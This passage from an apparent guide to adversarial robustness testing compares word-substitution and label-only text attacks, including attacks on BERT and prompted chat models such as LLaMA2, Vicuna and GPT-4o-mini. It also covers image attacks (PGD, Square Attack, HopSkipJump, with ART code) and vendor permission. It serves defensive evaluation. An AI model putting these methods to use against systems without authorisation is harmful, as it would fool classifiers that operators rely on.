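Yoo and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by attacking a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. They ranked words by the effect of deleting them, and varied the source of substitutes and the checks. The success rate was 33.7% with word vectors, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, a database that breaks words down into units of meaning. When they kept the word vectors and changed only the search method, the rates ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%. Varying the permitted changes therefore shifted the success rate by up to 58 percentage points, compared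 with 17 for varying the search method.

A rough comparison with TextFooler's original results also suggests that stricter checks lower the success rate. Jin and colleagues' figures for BERT on Yelp imply a success rate of 93%, while Yoo and colleagues got 33.7% with the same kind of ranking and word vectors. The two BERT models were not identical, but the checks probably explain most of the gap. Jin and colleagues accepted words with a similarity of 0.7, while Yoo and colleagues required 0.9 and applied a strict check to the whole sentence.

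TextAttack's developers therefore advise against comparing unmodified recipes, but researchers still do it. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compares TextFooler with A2T and concludes that manipulating "tokens" is a stronger strategy than manipulating gradients. But A2T swaps words too, takes them from the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler, and uses gradients only to decide which words to change first. It also limits the share of changed words, so the comparison doesn't show which strategy is stronger.

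Denominators differ too. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), like *TextDecepter*, divides the number of flipped labels by all test inputs.

A team can fairly compare two vendors' services by running the same recipe, with identical settings, against both. To compare two search methods, it should keep the other three parts of the attack the same.

### The 2020 search benchmark

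Yoo and colleagues ran their benchmark because researchers who introduced new attacks often changed both the search and the constraints, which made it impossible to tell which change had helped. One of their examples was TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues had compared with an older attack that used a different constraint on the text.

Researchers used TextAttack to run each search method within three fixed sets of permitted changes. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text. The test data came from Yelp reviews, film reviews and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

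The simplest method, greedy search, tries every permitted one-word change, keeps the best and repeats. Beam search keeps several of the best altered texts at each step, up to eight in this benchmark. Genetic search and particle swarm optimisation keep a population of 60 altered texts and combine the better ones over up to 20 rounds. These are the results for BERT with word-vector substitutes and no query cap. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

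| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

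Particle swarm found the most errors on Yelp, but needed more than 100 times as many queries as ranking by deletion. Across the benchmark, excluding one extreme case, it needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as the widest beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher. The genetic search also needed more queries than the widest beam search in 11 of the 15 tests, but had a higher success rate in only one.

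Much of the difference in the number of queries comes from text length. Ranking looks up substitutes for each word once, so its number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. Greedy search goes through the whole text again after every change, so its number of queries grows with the square of the length. On film reviews, the two methods used nearly the same number. *Searching for a Search Method* recommends beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. When few queries were allowed, ranking was usually the better choice, even if a slower search would eventually have found more errors.

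This suggests that the complaint team could feasibly run greedy or beam search on its shorter messages. The benchmark tested BERT and LSTMs, the usual targets in 2020, and included no large language models. Its figures for query growth should still hold, because they follow from how the searches work, but its success rates apply only to the two models it tested.

### Random alteration without a search

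TextAttack's "augment" command, which makes extra training data, alters texts without querying any classifier. The user chooses which changes to make, the share of words to alter and the number of copies to make of each text. A team can send those copies to its service as a low-effort test.

For example, the team could make five altered copies of each of the 460 messages, send all 2,300 and count the messages for which at least one copy gets the wrong label. This takes about 3% of the queries estimated for TextFooler and needs only labels. The team should choose synonym or character changes. EasyDataAugmenter, one of the ready-made options, also deletes words at random, and deleting "broken" changes the correct label.

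Random alteration finds fewer errors because it learns nothing from the answers. If a share $p$ of the permitted alterations causes an error, the chance that at least one of $k$ random copies does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In the earlier example of one error among 200 one-word changes, testing five random copies finds the error about 2.5% of the time, and testing 50 finds it about 22% of the time. The gap between random copies and a search widens when an error requires two or three changes together. A search can keep a swap that lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.80 and build on it, while a random copy has to include all the right swaps at once.

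The random-order search in the 2020 benchmark alters words in an arbitrary order but still uses the scores to choose the best substitute for each one. With HowNet substitutes on film reviews, it succeeded against BERT 48.8% of the time, compared with 53.6% for ranking words by deletion and 78.6% for greedy search. A fully random test would also choose the substitutes at random, so it would probably succeed less often.

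Some researchers deliberately use a test without a search. In its text experiment, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applies surface changes fixed in advance instead of running an automated attack. That is a reasonable way to study untidy input, but the result should have a name that describes the test, such as "accuracy under random synonym changes". Calling it accuracy under attack would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

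### When the service returns only a label

If the complaint service stops returning scores and gives only labels, TextFooler's five deletions produce four answers of "complaint" and one of "not complaint". The deletions still show that "broken" matters, but they can't rank "part" above "arrived". In a longer complaint with several angry sentences, removing any single word may leave the label unchanged, so there would be no ranking. Choosing a replacement for "broken" fails as well, because "damaged", "cracked" and "busted" all return "complaint", so there is no best swap to keep.

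A team could convert the labels to scores of 1 and 0, and TextFooler would still run. But it would find few errors, and the team could mistake the low count for robustness.

Many label-only attacks avoid the problem by replacing words with random synonyms until the label flips, then restoring as many of the original words as possible without flipping it back. On the example message, an attack might change "arrived" to "came", "broken" to "busted", "replacement" to "spare" and finally "part" to "component", when the service returns "not complaint". The attack then restores "arrived", "replacement" and "broken" one at a time, and the label stays wrong each time, leaving "The replacement component arrived broken".

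That took eight queries: one for the original, four for the changes and three for the restorations. This was fewer than TextFooler's 12, mostly because the message is so short. In a 150-word complaint, the first stage may change dozens of words, and testing each restoration takes a query.

Label-only attacks differ mainly in how they improve this clumsy first result. HLA uses a genetic search. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate a useful direction in the space of word vectors. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes random new synonyms for the words already changed, then calculates locally whether each proposal is worth a query. The calculation favours positions where changes have often succeeded, and texts that stay fluent and close to the original. It is partly random, so the attack sometimes tries a less promising text.

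Guo and colleagues set their budgets according to how many queries TextFooler typically needs, and counted the queries for the random start. They attacked BERT with 500 texts from each dataset and gave TextFooler access to scores. They reported one success rate for all five label-only attacks, which share a starting method.

| Texts, average length | Query budget | TextFooler | Label-only attacks | Words changed by LBA |
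|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 20 words | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| Film reviews, 20 words | 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| News, 43 words | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| News, 43 words | 300 | 55.9% | 87.7% | 12.7% |
| Yelp, 152 words | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Yelp, 152 words | 600 | 80.1% | 99.6% | 6.6% |
| IMDB film reviews, 215 words | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| IMDB film reviews, 215 words | 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% |

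The label-only attacks succeed more often than TextFooler, even though they have less information, for two reasons. First, TextFooler spends many of its queries ranking words before it changes any. With a 20-word review and a budget of 50 queries, the ranking alone can take 20 queries. Second, the label-only attacks have a looser limit. Their random start checks part of speech but sets no minimum sentence similarity, so it can keep replacing words until the label flips. With 50 queries, HLA's altered film reviews differed from the originals in 31% of their words. Because the limits differ, comparing TextFooler with the label-only attacks has the same weakness as ranking recipes.

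LBA's main advantage is that it changes fewer words. On film reviews with a budget of 50, it altered 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for TextHoaxer, the next best label-only attack. But when ten volunteers judged a sample of LBA's altered film reviews, made with a budget of 100, their answers matched the original label only 70.4% of the time, so some of the "successes" had probably changed the correct answer. On the longer IMDB reviews, the volunteers matched the original label 90.6% of the time.

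Other attacks start from the unaltered text and estimate which words matter. LimeAttack fits a simple local model to the service's answers and uses it to estimate each word's importance. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PivotAttack* that such methods usually score words one at a time and can miss combinations. PivotAttack looks for a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a group, it keeps those words fixed, blanks out other words at random and checks how often the label stays the same. If a message is nearly always labelled "complaint" as long as it contains "broken", then "broken" is a good word to attack. In one film review from the paper, the group was "great" and "character", because keeping "great" alone did not preserve the label reliably enough.

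This testing uses many queries, so PivotAttack limits it to part of the query budget. It also stops early on texts whose label rarely changes under random blanking. Liang and colleagues report that, with a budget of 100 queries per text, PivotAttack balanced success rate and number of changed words better than seven earlier label-only attacks.

A weaker attack sometimes succeeds where a stronger one fails, so Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, run three label-only attacks in sequence under one shared budget. If one attack fails, the next starts again from the original text. They chose the sequence once, using a BERT model and 100 film reviews, then applied it unchanged to other models and datasets. They report that it beat each attack alone and two of other researchers' hand-built sequences. This comparison is fairer than the one with TextFooler because all the attacks had to meet the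 same limits on changed words and sentence similarity.

For the complaint service, running a second label-only attack may therefore be more useful than giving the first one a larger budget. The team should count a message as robust only if every attack fails on it, the same rule AutoAttack uses for images.

A team can also prepare altered texts on another model instead of running the search on the service. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents two automated methods in which large language models write the altered texts, and reports that these texts also cause errors in models that were not used to make them. Such transfer is never certain, so if the texts fail against the service, that is weak evidence that the service is robust.

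### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are fine-tuned, meaning that developers took a pre-trained language model and trained it further on labelled examples of one task. A vendor can now skip that training by giving a general large language model an instruction such as "Answer complaint or not complaint", followed by the message to classify, and turning the written answer into a label. The vendor's customer may not know which kind the vendor uses, and it would be useful to know whether one is usually more robust.

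Guo and colleagues attacked both kinds. Besides BERT, they tested the chat models LLaMA2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, and a model that their tables call GPT-4o, though their description of the set-up names a variant of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These are the success rates for the label-only attacks at the smallest budgets, with the share of words LBA changed in brackets:

| Classifier | Film reviews, 50 queries | Yelp, 200 queries |
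|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 90.7% (14.0%) | 97.1% (8.2%) |
| LLaMA2 | 89.6% (14.9%) | 63.1% (12.9%) |
| Vicuna | 96.6% (11.4%) | 74.7% (9.8%) |
| "GPT-4o" | 71.7% (19.8%) | 50.7% (22.3%) |

All three chat models were more robust than BERT on the longer Yelp reviews, but only the OpenAI model was clearly more robust on short film reviews. The chat models are also much larger than BERT and were trained on far more text, so the difference may have little to do with prompting.

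Testing the same model both prompted and fine-tuned gives a cleaner comparison. Liang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe the prompted version as highly vulnerable and the fine-tuned version as robust, although PivotAttack was still the most effective attack against the fine-tuned version.

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) finds a smaller difference between the fine-tuned and prompted versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model judged factual claims using the relevant evidence, after another language model had rewritten the claims to make them more persuasive. On the FEVER dataset, this reduced the fine-tuned version's accuracy from 90.3% to 76.1%, and the prompted version's to 77.1% from a slightly lower starting point. On FEVEROUS, a related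 dataset, the fine-tuned version was 76.5% accurate after the attack and the prompted version 69.1%. Simpler changes (synonym swaps, character changes, reordered words or paraphrases) did less damage, leaving the prompted version 81% to 86% accurate on FEVER.

Fine-tuning the same model seems to improve robustness somewhat or make little difference. A much larger prompted model can be more robust than a small fine-tuned one, especially on long texts. The named language models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to a service built on a current model. The complaint team can't infer its service's robustness from the vendor's choice of method and has to measure it.

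## How do the image attacks work, with and without the model's weights?

Text attacks replace characters or words, while an image attack can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Suppose the company that uses the complaint service also lets customers attach photographs, and a second classifier labels the part in each one "damaged" or "intact". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, too many to test one at a time. If the attacker has the model's weights (white-box access, which CleverHans was built for), one gradient computation gives the direction in which to change each number. Without the weights, the attacker has to infer the directions from the classifier's outputs or compute them on another model.

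### The fast gradient sign method

A maximum-change limit $\varepsilon$, such as 8/255, applies to each colour value separately, so all of them can move by up to 8 steps at once. Within that limit, the attack tries to raise the model's loss $J$, the measure of error that training tries to lower. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

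where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the number is zero).

The method treats the loss as linear in the pixel values. Under that assumption, the strongest attack changes every value by the full limit, $\varepsilon$, and uses the gradient only to decide whether to raise or lower it. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes an error more likely but, as Papernot and colleagues note, also makes the change easier for a person to see.

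An invented image with only two pixels shows how the straight-line assumption can fail. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to the two pixels, counted in steps of 1/255, and suppose the loss changes by

$$L(u, v) = 3u - v + \tfrac{1}{2}uv.$$

At the original image, where $u$ and $v$ are both 0, the gradient is $(3, -1)$. The fast gradient sign method therefore raises the first pixel by 8 and lowers the second by 8. If the pixels started at 128 and 51, they end at 136 and 43. If the loss were linear, it would rise by $8 \times 3 + 8 \times 1 = 32$. It actually changes by $24 + 8 - 32 = 0$, because raising the first pixel reverses the effect of the second, and the method does not recompute the gradient.

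### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted one. A permitted value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 4/255$, PGD does much better on the two-pixel image:

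| Step | Gradient before the step | Position before projection | Position after projection | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | 8 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | 24 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (12, 4) | (8, 4) | 36 |
| 4 | (5, 3) | (12, 8) | (8, 8) | 48 |

After the first step, the gradient for the second pixel changes sign, so PGD starts moving that pixel the other way. It reaches a loss of 48, the highest the limit allows.

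PGD's result also depends on its starting point. From $(-7, -7)$, which is also within the limit, the gradient is $(-0.5, -4.5)$. PGD moves to $(-8, -8)$ and stays there, because the gradient still points outwards. The loss has risen by only 16, so testers often run PGD from several random starting points and keep the best result.

### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack uses fixed settings, so the tester doesn't have to choose PGD's step size, number of steps, number of starts or loss. Its main component, APGD, begins with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

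AutoAttack first runs APGD with the usual loss, then a targeted version that aims at particular wrong labels in turn and keeps any success. It then runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and finally Square Attack. Each attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed, which saves time and keeps the worst result for each image.

Counting an image as fooled if any attack succeeds on it is stricter than using the best single attack's total. Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs correctly and APGD fools it on 40 of them. Square Attack, run on all 100, fools it on 30, including five on which APGD failed. Accuracy under attack is then 55%, compared with 60% under APGD alone.

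AutoAttack's standard settings don't suit the photo classifier, which has only two labels. Targeted APGD needs at least four, because its loss includes the third- and fourth-highest scores. The team could instead use Square Attack and APGD with the usual loss, but should report that choice because the result would not be a standard AutoAttack score.

### Fixed limits, smallest changes and accuracy curves

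PGD looks for the largest error it can cause within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while other attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. DeepFool treats the boundaries between labels as flat and moves the image towards the nearest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for how far the image is from being misclassified. It is slow because it has to search for the right balance between them.

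A smallest-change attack can succeed with changes smaller than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, as Papernot and colleagues point out. Rounding can remove these changes when the team saves the image as an ordinary file. If the classifier receives image files, the team should round each altered image and check that it still causes an error.

A fixed-limit test gives one yes-or-no answer per image, while a smallest-change test gives a distance, which the tester can use to calculate accuracy at every limit. For example, an image that needs a change of 5/255 counts as robust at 4/255 but not at 8/255. A fixed-limit attack can also produce these distances if the tester repeats it with different limits to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues did this with APGD and found that it matched or beat most attacks designed to find small changes.

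Two invented classifiers show what a single limit can hide:

| Largest permitted change | Accuracy of classifier A | Accuracy of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 95% | 86% |
| 2/255 | 88% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 74% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 50% |
| 16/255 | 6% | 28% |

A and B look equally robust at 8/255, but the full curve shows that A is better against very faint changes and B against stronger ones. The choice between them therefore depends on how much an attacker could alter a photograph without anyone noticing. The median smallest change, which papers often report, has the same weakness as a single limit because it marks only the point where half the attacks succeed.

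Curves also help in comparing attacks. Cinà and colleagues built a reference curve from the smallest change that any of their attacks found for each image. They scored each attack by how much of the area above that curve it covered, so an attack that matched the curve everywhere would score 100%. Across five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, APGD scored 97.5% under a maximum-change limit and the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, but APGD took about 90 times as long. The single-step fast gradient sign method is useful for checking a setup quickly, but its failure to fool a classifier is weak evidence of robustness.

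### Square Attack, when the classifier returns scores

Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced Square Attack partly because earlier score-based attacks needed too many queries. It tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label:

$$m(x') = F_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x').$$

When the margin falls below zero, the classifier gives a wrong label. Suppose the photo classifier gives a cracked part scores of 0.91 for "damaged" and 0.09 for "intact", a margin of 0.82. Under a limit of 8/255, the attack proceeds as follows:

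1. It covers the photograph with thin vertical stripes. In each stripe, every colour channel moves up or down by the full 8 steps.
2. It picks a square at a random position and replaces the changes inside it with new ones, again of 8 steps up or down.
3. It sends the result to the classifier. If the margin has fallen, say to 0.70, it keeps the new square, and otherwise it restores the old one.
4. It repeats this with squares that gradually become smaller, until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out.

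Each proposal uses one query. Using the full 8 steps every time simplifies the search, because successful alterations often lie at the edge of the limit. Squares also suit image models, many of which process a picture in small neighbouring patches.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the most extensive comparison of such attacks, tested 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer-based ones. Most of its query tests on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, used 1,000 images, a maximum change of 0.03 (slightly less than 8/255) and a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack performed best among the attacks based on random search.

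The attack succeeded on 31% of images at a limit of 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255. Zheng and colleagues don't name the target model for these results, although their other query tests mainly targeted an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image model. Every score-based attack except one reached 100% at 32/255, so comparing attacks at that limit would show almost nothing about which is stronger.

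The number of queries an attack needs varies widely between images. Images that needed many queries, or on which every attack failed, tended to lie far from the boundary between labels. A small trial on easy photographs can therefore underestimate the number of queries needed. Newer models, such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, generally required more queries per successful attack than ResNet-50.

All these figures are for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. For targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong label, Zheng and colleagues raised the cap to 100,000 queries because most attacks would otherwise have failed on every image. A classifier with two labels avoids this difficulty because there is only one wrong label.

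### HopSkipJump, when the classifier returns only labels

If the service returns only "damaged" or "intact", Square Attack has no score to show whether a new square has helped. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that researchers generally consider label-only attacks harder than score-based ones. HopSkipJump, which needs only labels, starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and brings it closer to the original photograph.

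1. The attack looks for a starting image with the wrong label. Random noise may be enough, or the team can supply a photograph of an intact part.
2. It searches between the starting image and the original for the boundary where the label changes. If the halfway image is still "intact", it tries one closer to the original, and if not, one further away. Each query halves the remaining gap.
3. At the boundary, it adds many small random changes to the image, one at a time, and records which label each one produces. From these answers it estimates the direction that leads most directly into the "intact" region.
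4. It steps in that direction. If the step lands on a "damaged" image, it halves the step and tries again.
5. It returns to the second stage from the new image, which usually leads to a boundary point closer to the original.

The direction in the third stage comes from an average. If $u_b$ is one of $B$ random directions, and $\phi_b$ is +1 when the small change in that direction gives the wrong label and −1 when it gives the correct one, a basic estimate is

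$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b \, u_b.$$

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack tries four random directions. The directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ give the wrong label, while $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ give the correct one. Reversing the last two and averaging all four gives $(0.7, 0.1)$, so raising the first pixel matters most. This estimate uses only the labels, not the scores. With 150,528 values instead of two, the estimate is much rougher, so the attack needs far more directions.

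If HopSkipJump finds a starting point, it nearly always returns a misclassified image, but that image may differ from the original by far more than 8/255. A 100% success rate is therefore meaningless until the team measures the size of every change and counts only the images within its limit. Zheng and colleagues compared label-only attacks in a similar way, by plotting how much the change shrank as the number of queries grew.

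HopSkipJump is a sound first choice because toolkits widely support it, but it is no longer the strongest label-only attack. In the *BlackboxBench* comparison, CISA, which also uses a surrogate model, shrank the change to the image fastest. Two random-search methods, RayS and SFA, also produced small changes with relatively few queries. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on defended ImageNet models, limiting the change to 0.03 and allowing up to 100,000 queries. RayS and SFA succeeded on more than 70% of images, compared with around 40% for three attacks built on HopSkipJump. If HopSkipJump is the only attack tried, its failure to get within the limit is weak evidence of robustness.

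### Connecting HopSkipJump to a service through ART

To run HopSkipJump through ART, the team writes a Python prediction function. The function must accept a batch of inputs and return one row per input, with one number per label. If the service returns only a label, the function puts 1 in that label's column and 0 in the others.

```python
import numpy as np
from art.estimators.classification import BlackBoxClassifier
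from art.attacks.evasion import HopSkipJump

queries = 0

def predict(images):
    global queries
    queries += len(images)
    rounded = np.round(images * 255).astype(np.uint8)
    labels = [ask_service(image) for image in rounded]  # 0 or 1
    return np.eye(2)[labels]

target = BlackBoxClassifier(
    predict, input_shape=(224, 224, 3),
    nb_classes=2, clip_values=(0.0, 1.0))

attack = HopSkipJump(target, norm=np.inf, max_iter=10)
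altered = attack.generate(x=photos)
```

The team has to write `ask_service`, which sends one image to the vendor and converts the answer to 0 for "intact" or 1 for "damaged". The wrapper, `BlackBoxClassifier`, gives ART the image size, number of labels and permitted range of pixel values. Rounding inside `predict` limits the attack to images that an ordinary file can store. Setting `norm` to infinity makes the attack reduce the largest change to any pixel value, which is the quantity that a limit such as 8/255 restricts.

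`photos` should contain only photographs that the service classifies correctly. An untargeted ART attack tries to change the service's current answer, so for a misclassified photograph it would search for the correct label. Afterwards, the team rounds the pixel values in `altered`, sends the images to the service again, and counts those that are misclassified and within the limit.

The counter in `predict` tracks the total number of queries because ART's settings don't cap it. The `max_eval` option limits only the random directions in each round. By default, ART tries about $100\sqrt{t}$ directions in round $t$, for 50 rounds, which takes almost 24,000 queries per photograph before counting the boundary searches. The ten rounds in the example take about 2,200 for the directions. For 400 photographs, that is roughly 900,000 queries with ten rounds and 9.6 million with 50, so the team should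 start with a few photographs and few rounds. It can also make `predict` stop the run when the counter reaches the query budget.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

In a transfer attack, the team runs PGD or a similar attack on a surrogate model whose weights it has, then sends the altered images to the real classifier. This takes one query per image because the search happens on the surrogate. The attack works because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, even when their designs differ. For the photo classifier, the team would first need a surrogate that distinguishes damaged parts from intact ones. It could make one by training a public image model further on its own labelled photographs.

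PGD can adapt too closely to the surrogate and find changes that work on no other model. Several methods are designed to prevent this. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the changes can't depend on exact pixel positions. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. MI-FGSM adds part of the previous steps to each new one, which keeps the search moving in a consistent direction. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM's changes transferred to other models best after 10 steps and less well after more.

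Success varies greatly with the target. On BlackboxBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, PGD transfer attacks have a success rate of 98.6% against VGG-19, 55.7% against ResNet-50 and 12.6% against PyramidNet. The rate is 4.4% against a WideResNet with adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. These rates also depend on the surrogate and the limit, so they are more useful for comparing the targets than for predicting success elsewhere.

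On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues' best combination of transfer methods succeeded on 78.5% of images at a limit of 0.03, averaged over 17 targets. This average overstates how well the attack would work on a vendor's model, because the targets included the five surrogates, and a team attacking a vendor's model wouldn't have that model's weights in its ensemble.

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the method. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared surrogates with and without adversarial training. Adversarially trained surrogates raised the attack success rate against adversarially trained targets by about 6 percentage points on average, but lowered it against an ordinary ResNet-50 by about 35 points. A team that doesn't know how the vendor trained its model should try both kinds.

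Some attacks take a likely attack direction from a surrogate model and correct it using the scores the target returns to queries. In *BlackboxBench*, these combined attacks were the most successful score-based attacks and needed the fewest queries, with MCG ranked first.

### How much difference does access make?

Djilani and colleagues attacked the same models with different levels of access, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. They define the success rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes. Both models in this table had adversarial training. Swin-L is larger, and its developers also used extensive pre-training and varied training images.

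| What the attack uses | Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | AutoAttack | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Scores | Square Attack | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Labels | SignFlip | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Scores and surrogates | TREMBA | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Surrogate only | MI-FGSM | 1.7% | 0.6% |

For ResNet-50, the success rate ranges from 1.7% to 43.8% with the same model and limit. A vendor could describe the model as highly robust or quite vulnerable by choosing which row to report. AutoAttack's lead over Square Attack is partly due to its design, which includes Square Attack as the last component.

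The low figures for TREMBA and MI-FGSM partly reflect their surrogates, which had no adversarial training. TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same limit. Djilani and colleagues also report 79% for Square Attack against an ordinary ResNet-50, but they link that figure to a limit of 16/255 in one place and give no limit in another, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 16% came from the defence.

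Zheng and colleagues found that defences had a much smaller effect. MCG's success rate fell by only 10% to 15% when they attacked defended models instead of an ordinary ResNet-50. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Djilani and colleagues, who didn't test MCG. Zheng and colleagues also used nearly twice the limit, allowed up to 100,000 queries, and included a defended model that had been trained only against changes of 1/255. Adversarial training clearly helps against many attacks that don't use the model's weights, but the evidence doesn't show that such attacks generally fail.

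A model that ranks well under white-box attacks may rank lower under other attacks. One model in *RobustBlack* combines a standard network with an adversarially trained one and ranks second under AutoAttack. But several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with simple adversarial training, probably because the attacks' surrogate models resembled its standard network. A team with the weights has good reason to run a transfer attack too.

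### Tables need different limits

Pixel attacks are designed for inputs where every number can change by the same small amount. In a table, a change of 0.03 might be trivial for a customer's income in dollars but impossible for a yes-or-no column. The tester also has to keep the columns that an applicant can't change constant, as in the earlier example of a bank's loan model.

Categories also cause difficulty because many models store "employed", "retired" and "student" as three columns, with a 1 in one and a 0 in the others. An attack that treats these as ordinary numbers could make an applicant 60% employed and 40% retired. Other columns depend on each other, so an attack that changes the loan amount also has to change the ratio of loan to income.

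HopSkipJump can still run on such a model, including one made of decision trees, which have no useful gradients. ART lets the tester pass a mask that keeps chosen columns fixed. The prediction function can handle the other rules by rounding whole numbers, choosing a single category and recalculating dependent columns before it queries the model. After the attack, the tester has to apply the same corrections to the final row and query the model again, because ART returns the uncorrected version. The attack counts as a success only if the corrected row still causes an error and stays within the bank's limits on how far each column may move.

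## How does a team take its first measurement?

The complaint service's team has chosen a toolkit and a first recipe, and could start an attack now. The score will be more useful if the team first writes down which attackers it is worried about, gets the vendor's permission and chooses its messages carefully. The first full measurement becomes the baseline for every later one, so a poor choice of messages or settings is hard to correct later.

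### Who might alter a message

One page is enough. For each kind of person who might alter a message, the team notes what that person wants, what they can see and what harm the error would do:

| Who | What they want | What they can see | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer in a hurry | A question labelled "complaint", so that staff read it first | How soon the reply comes | Real complaints wait longer |
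| A dealer who forwards customers' messages and loses a bonus when complaints rise | A complaint labelled "not complaint" | A monthly count of complaints | Staff read serious complaints late |
| Someone with their own account at the same vendor | Either error | Labels and scores for any text they send | Either of the above, with wordings that they can share |

The dealer never sees a score. But if the vendor sells accounts to anyone, an attacker can use their own account to find a wording that fools the classifier and use it against the company later, so an attack with score access is realistic here. According to the page, a missed complaint also does more harm than a false one, so the team will report the two errors separately.

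### Permission from the vendor

An attack sends thousands of nearly identical messages in a few hours. The vendor may mistake this for a fault, an attempt to copy the model, or abuse. If the vendor blocks the account, the company's real messages go unlabelled, so the team should get the vendor's permission first and use a separate test account.

Vendors' terms differ, and a signed contract may override the terms on the website. The team should read both, along with any acceptable-use policy, for clauses on:

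- automated access and request rates
- security testing, or attempts to get round safeguards
- reverse engineering, and training other models on the service's answers, which could rule out a surrogate model
- benchmarking and publishing the results
- the vendor's right to keep submitted messages or train on them.

If the terms don't mention adversarial testing, the team still needs to ask. Some vendors build their service on another company's language model, and then the supplier's terms may apply as well. A short request is easier to approve than a general question about "security research":

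> We would like to test how the complaint classifier responds to small wording changes in our own messages. We would send at most 300,000 requests from our test account between 12 and 23 October, at no more than five per second. We will not try to copy the model, reach other customers' data or overload the service. Please confirm in writing that our contract allows this, and tell us whether you keep these messages or train on them.

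If the vendor offers a test version of the service, the team can use it as long as the vendor confirms that it runs the same model with the same settings as the live service. Otherwise the score is for a system that the company doesn't use.

If the vendor refuses, the team should not spread the queries over several accounts or slow them down to avoid notice. It can ask the vendor to run the attack on the team's messages and return the result for each one, or ask for an independent test report that states the perturbation limit and query budget. It may still be able to measure clean accuracy, since sending 500 ordinary messages is normal use under most contracts. The team can also test a local surrogate model, but a good result on the surrogate is very little evidence that the service is robust. If none of this works, the team should record the service's robustness as unmeasured and ask for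 a right to test when the contract is up for renewal.

A downloaded model is simpler, because the queries never leave the team's own computers. The team only has to read the licence.

### The frozen test set

The test messages should come from the company's own traffic, because a service's accuracy on a convenient substitute such as film reviews is a poor guide to its accuracy on messages about broken parts. The team draws messages at random from, say, the last three months and removes duplicates and automatic replies. It replaces real names and account numbers with invented ones, so the CheckList recipe still has names and numbers to alter.

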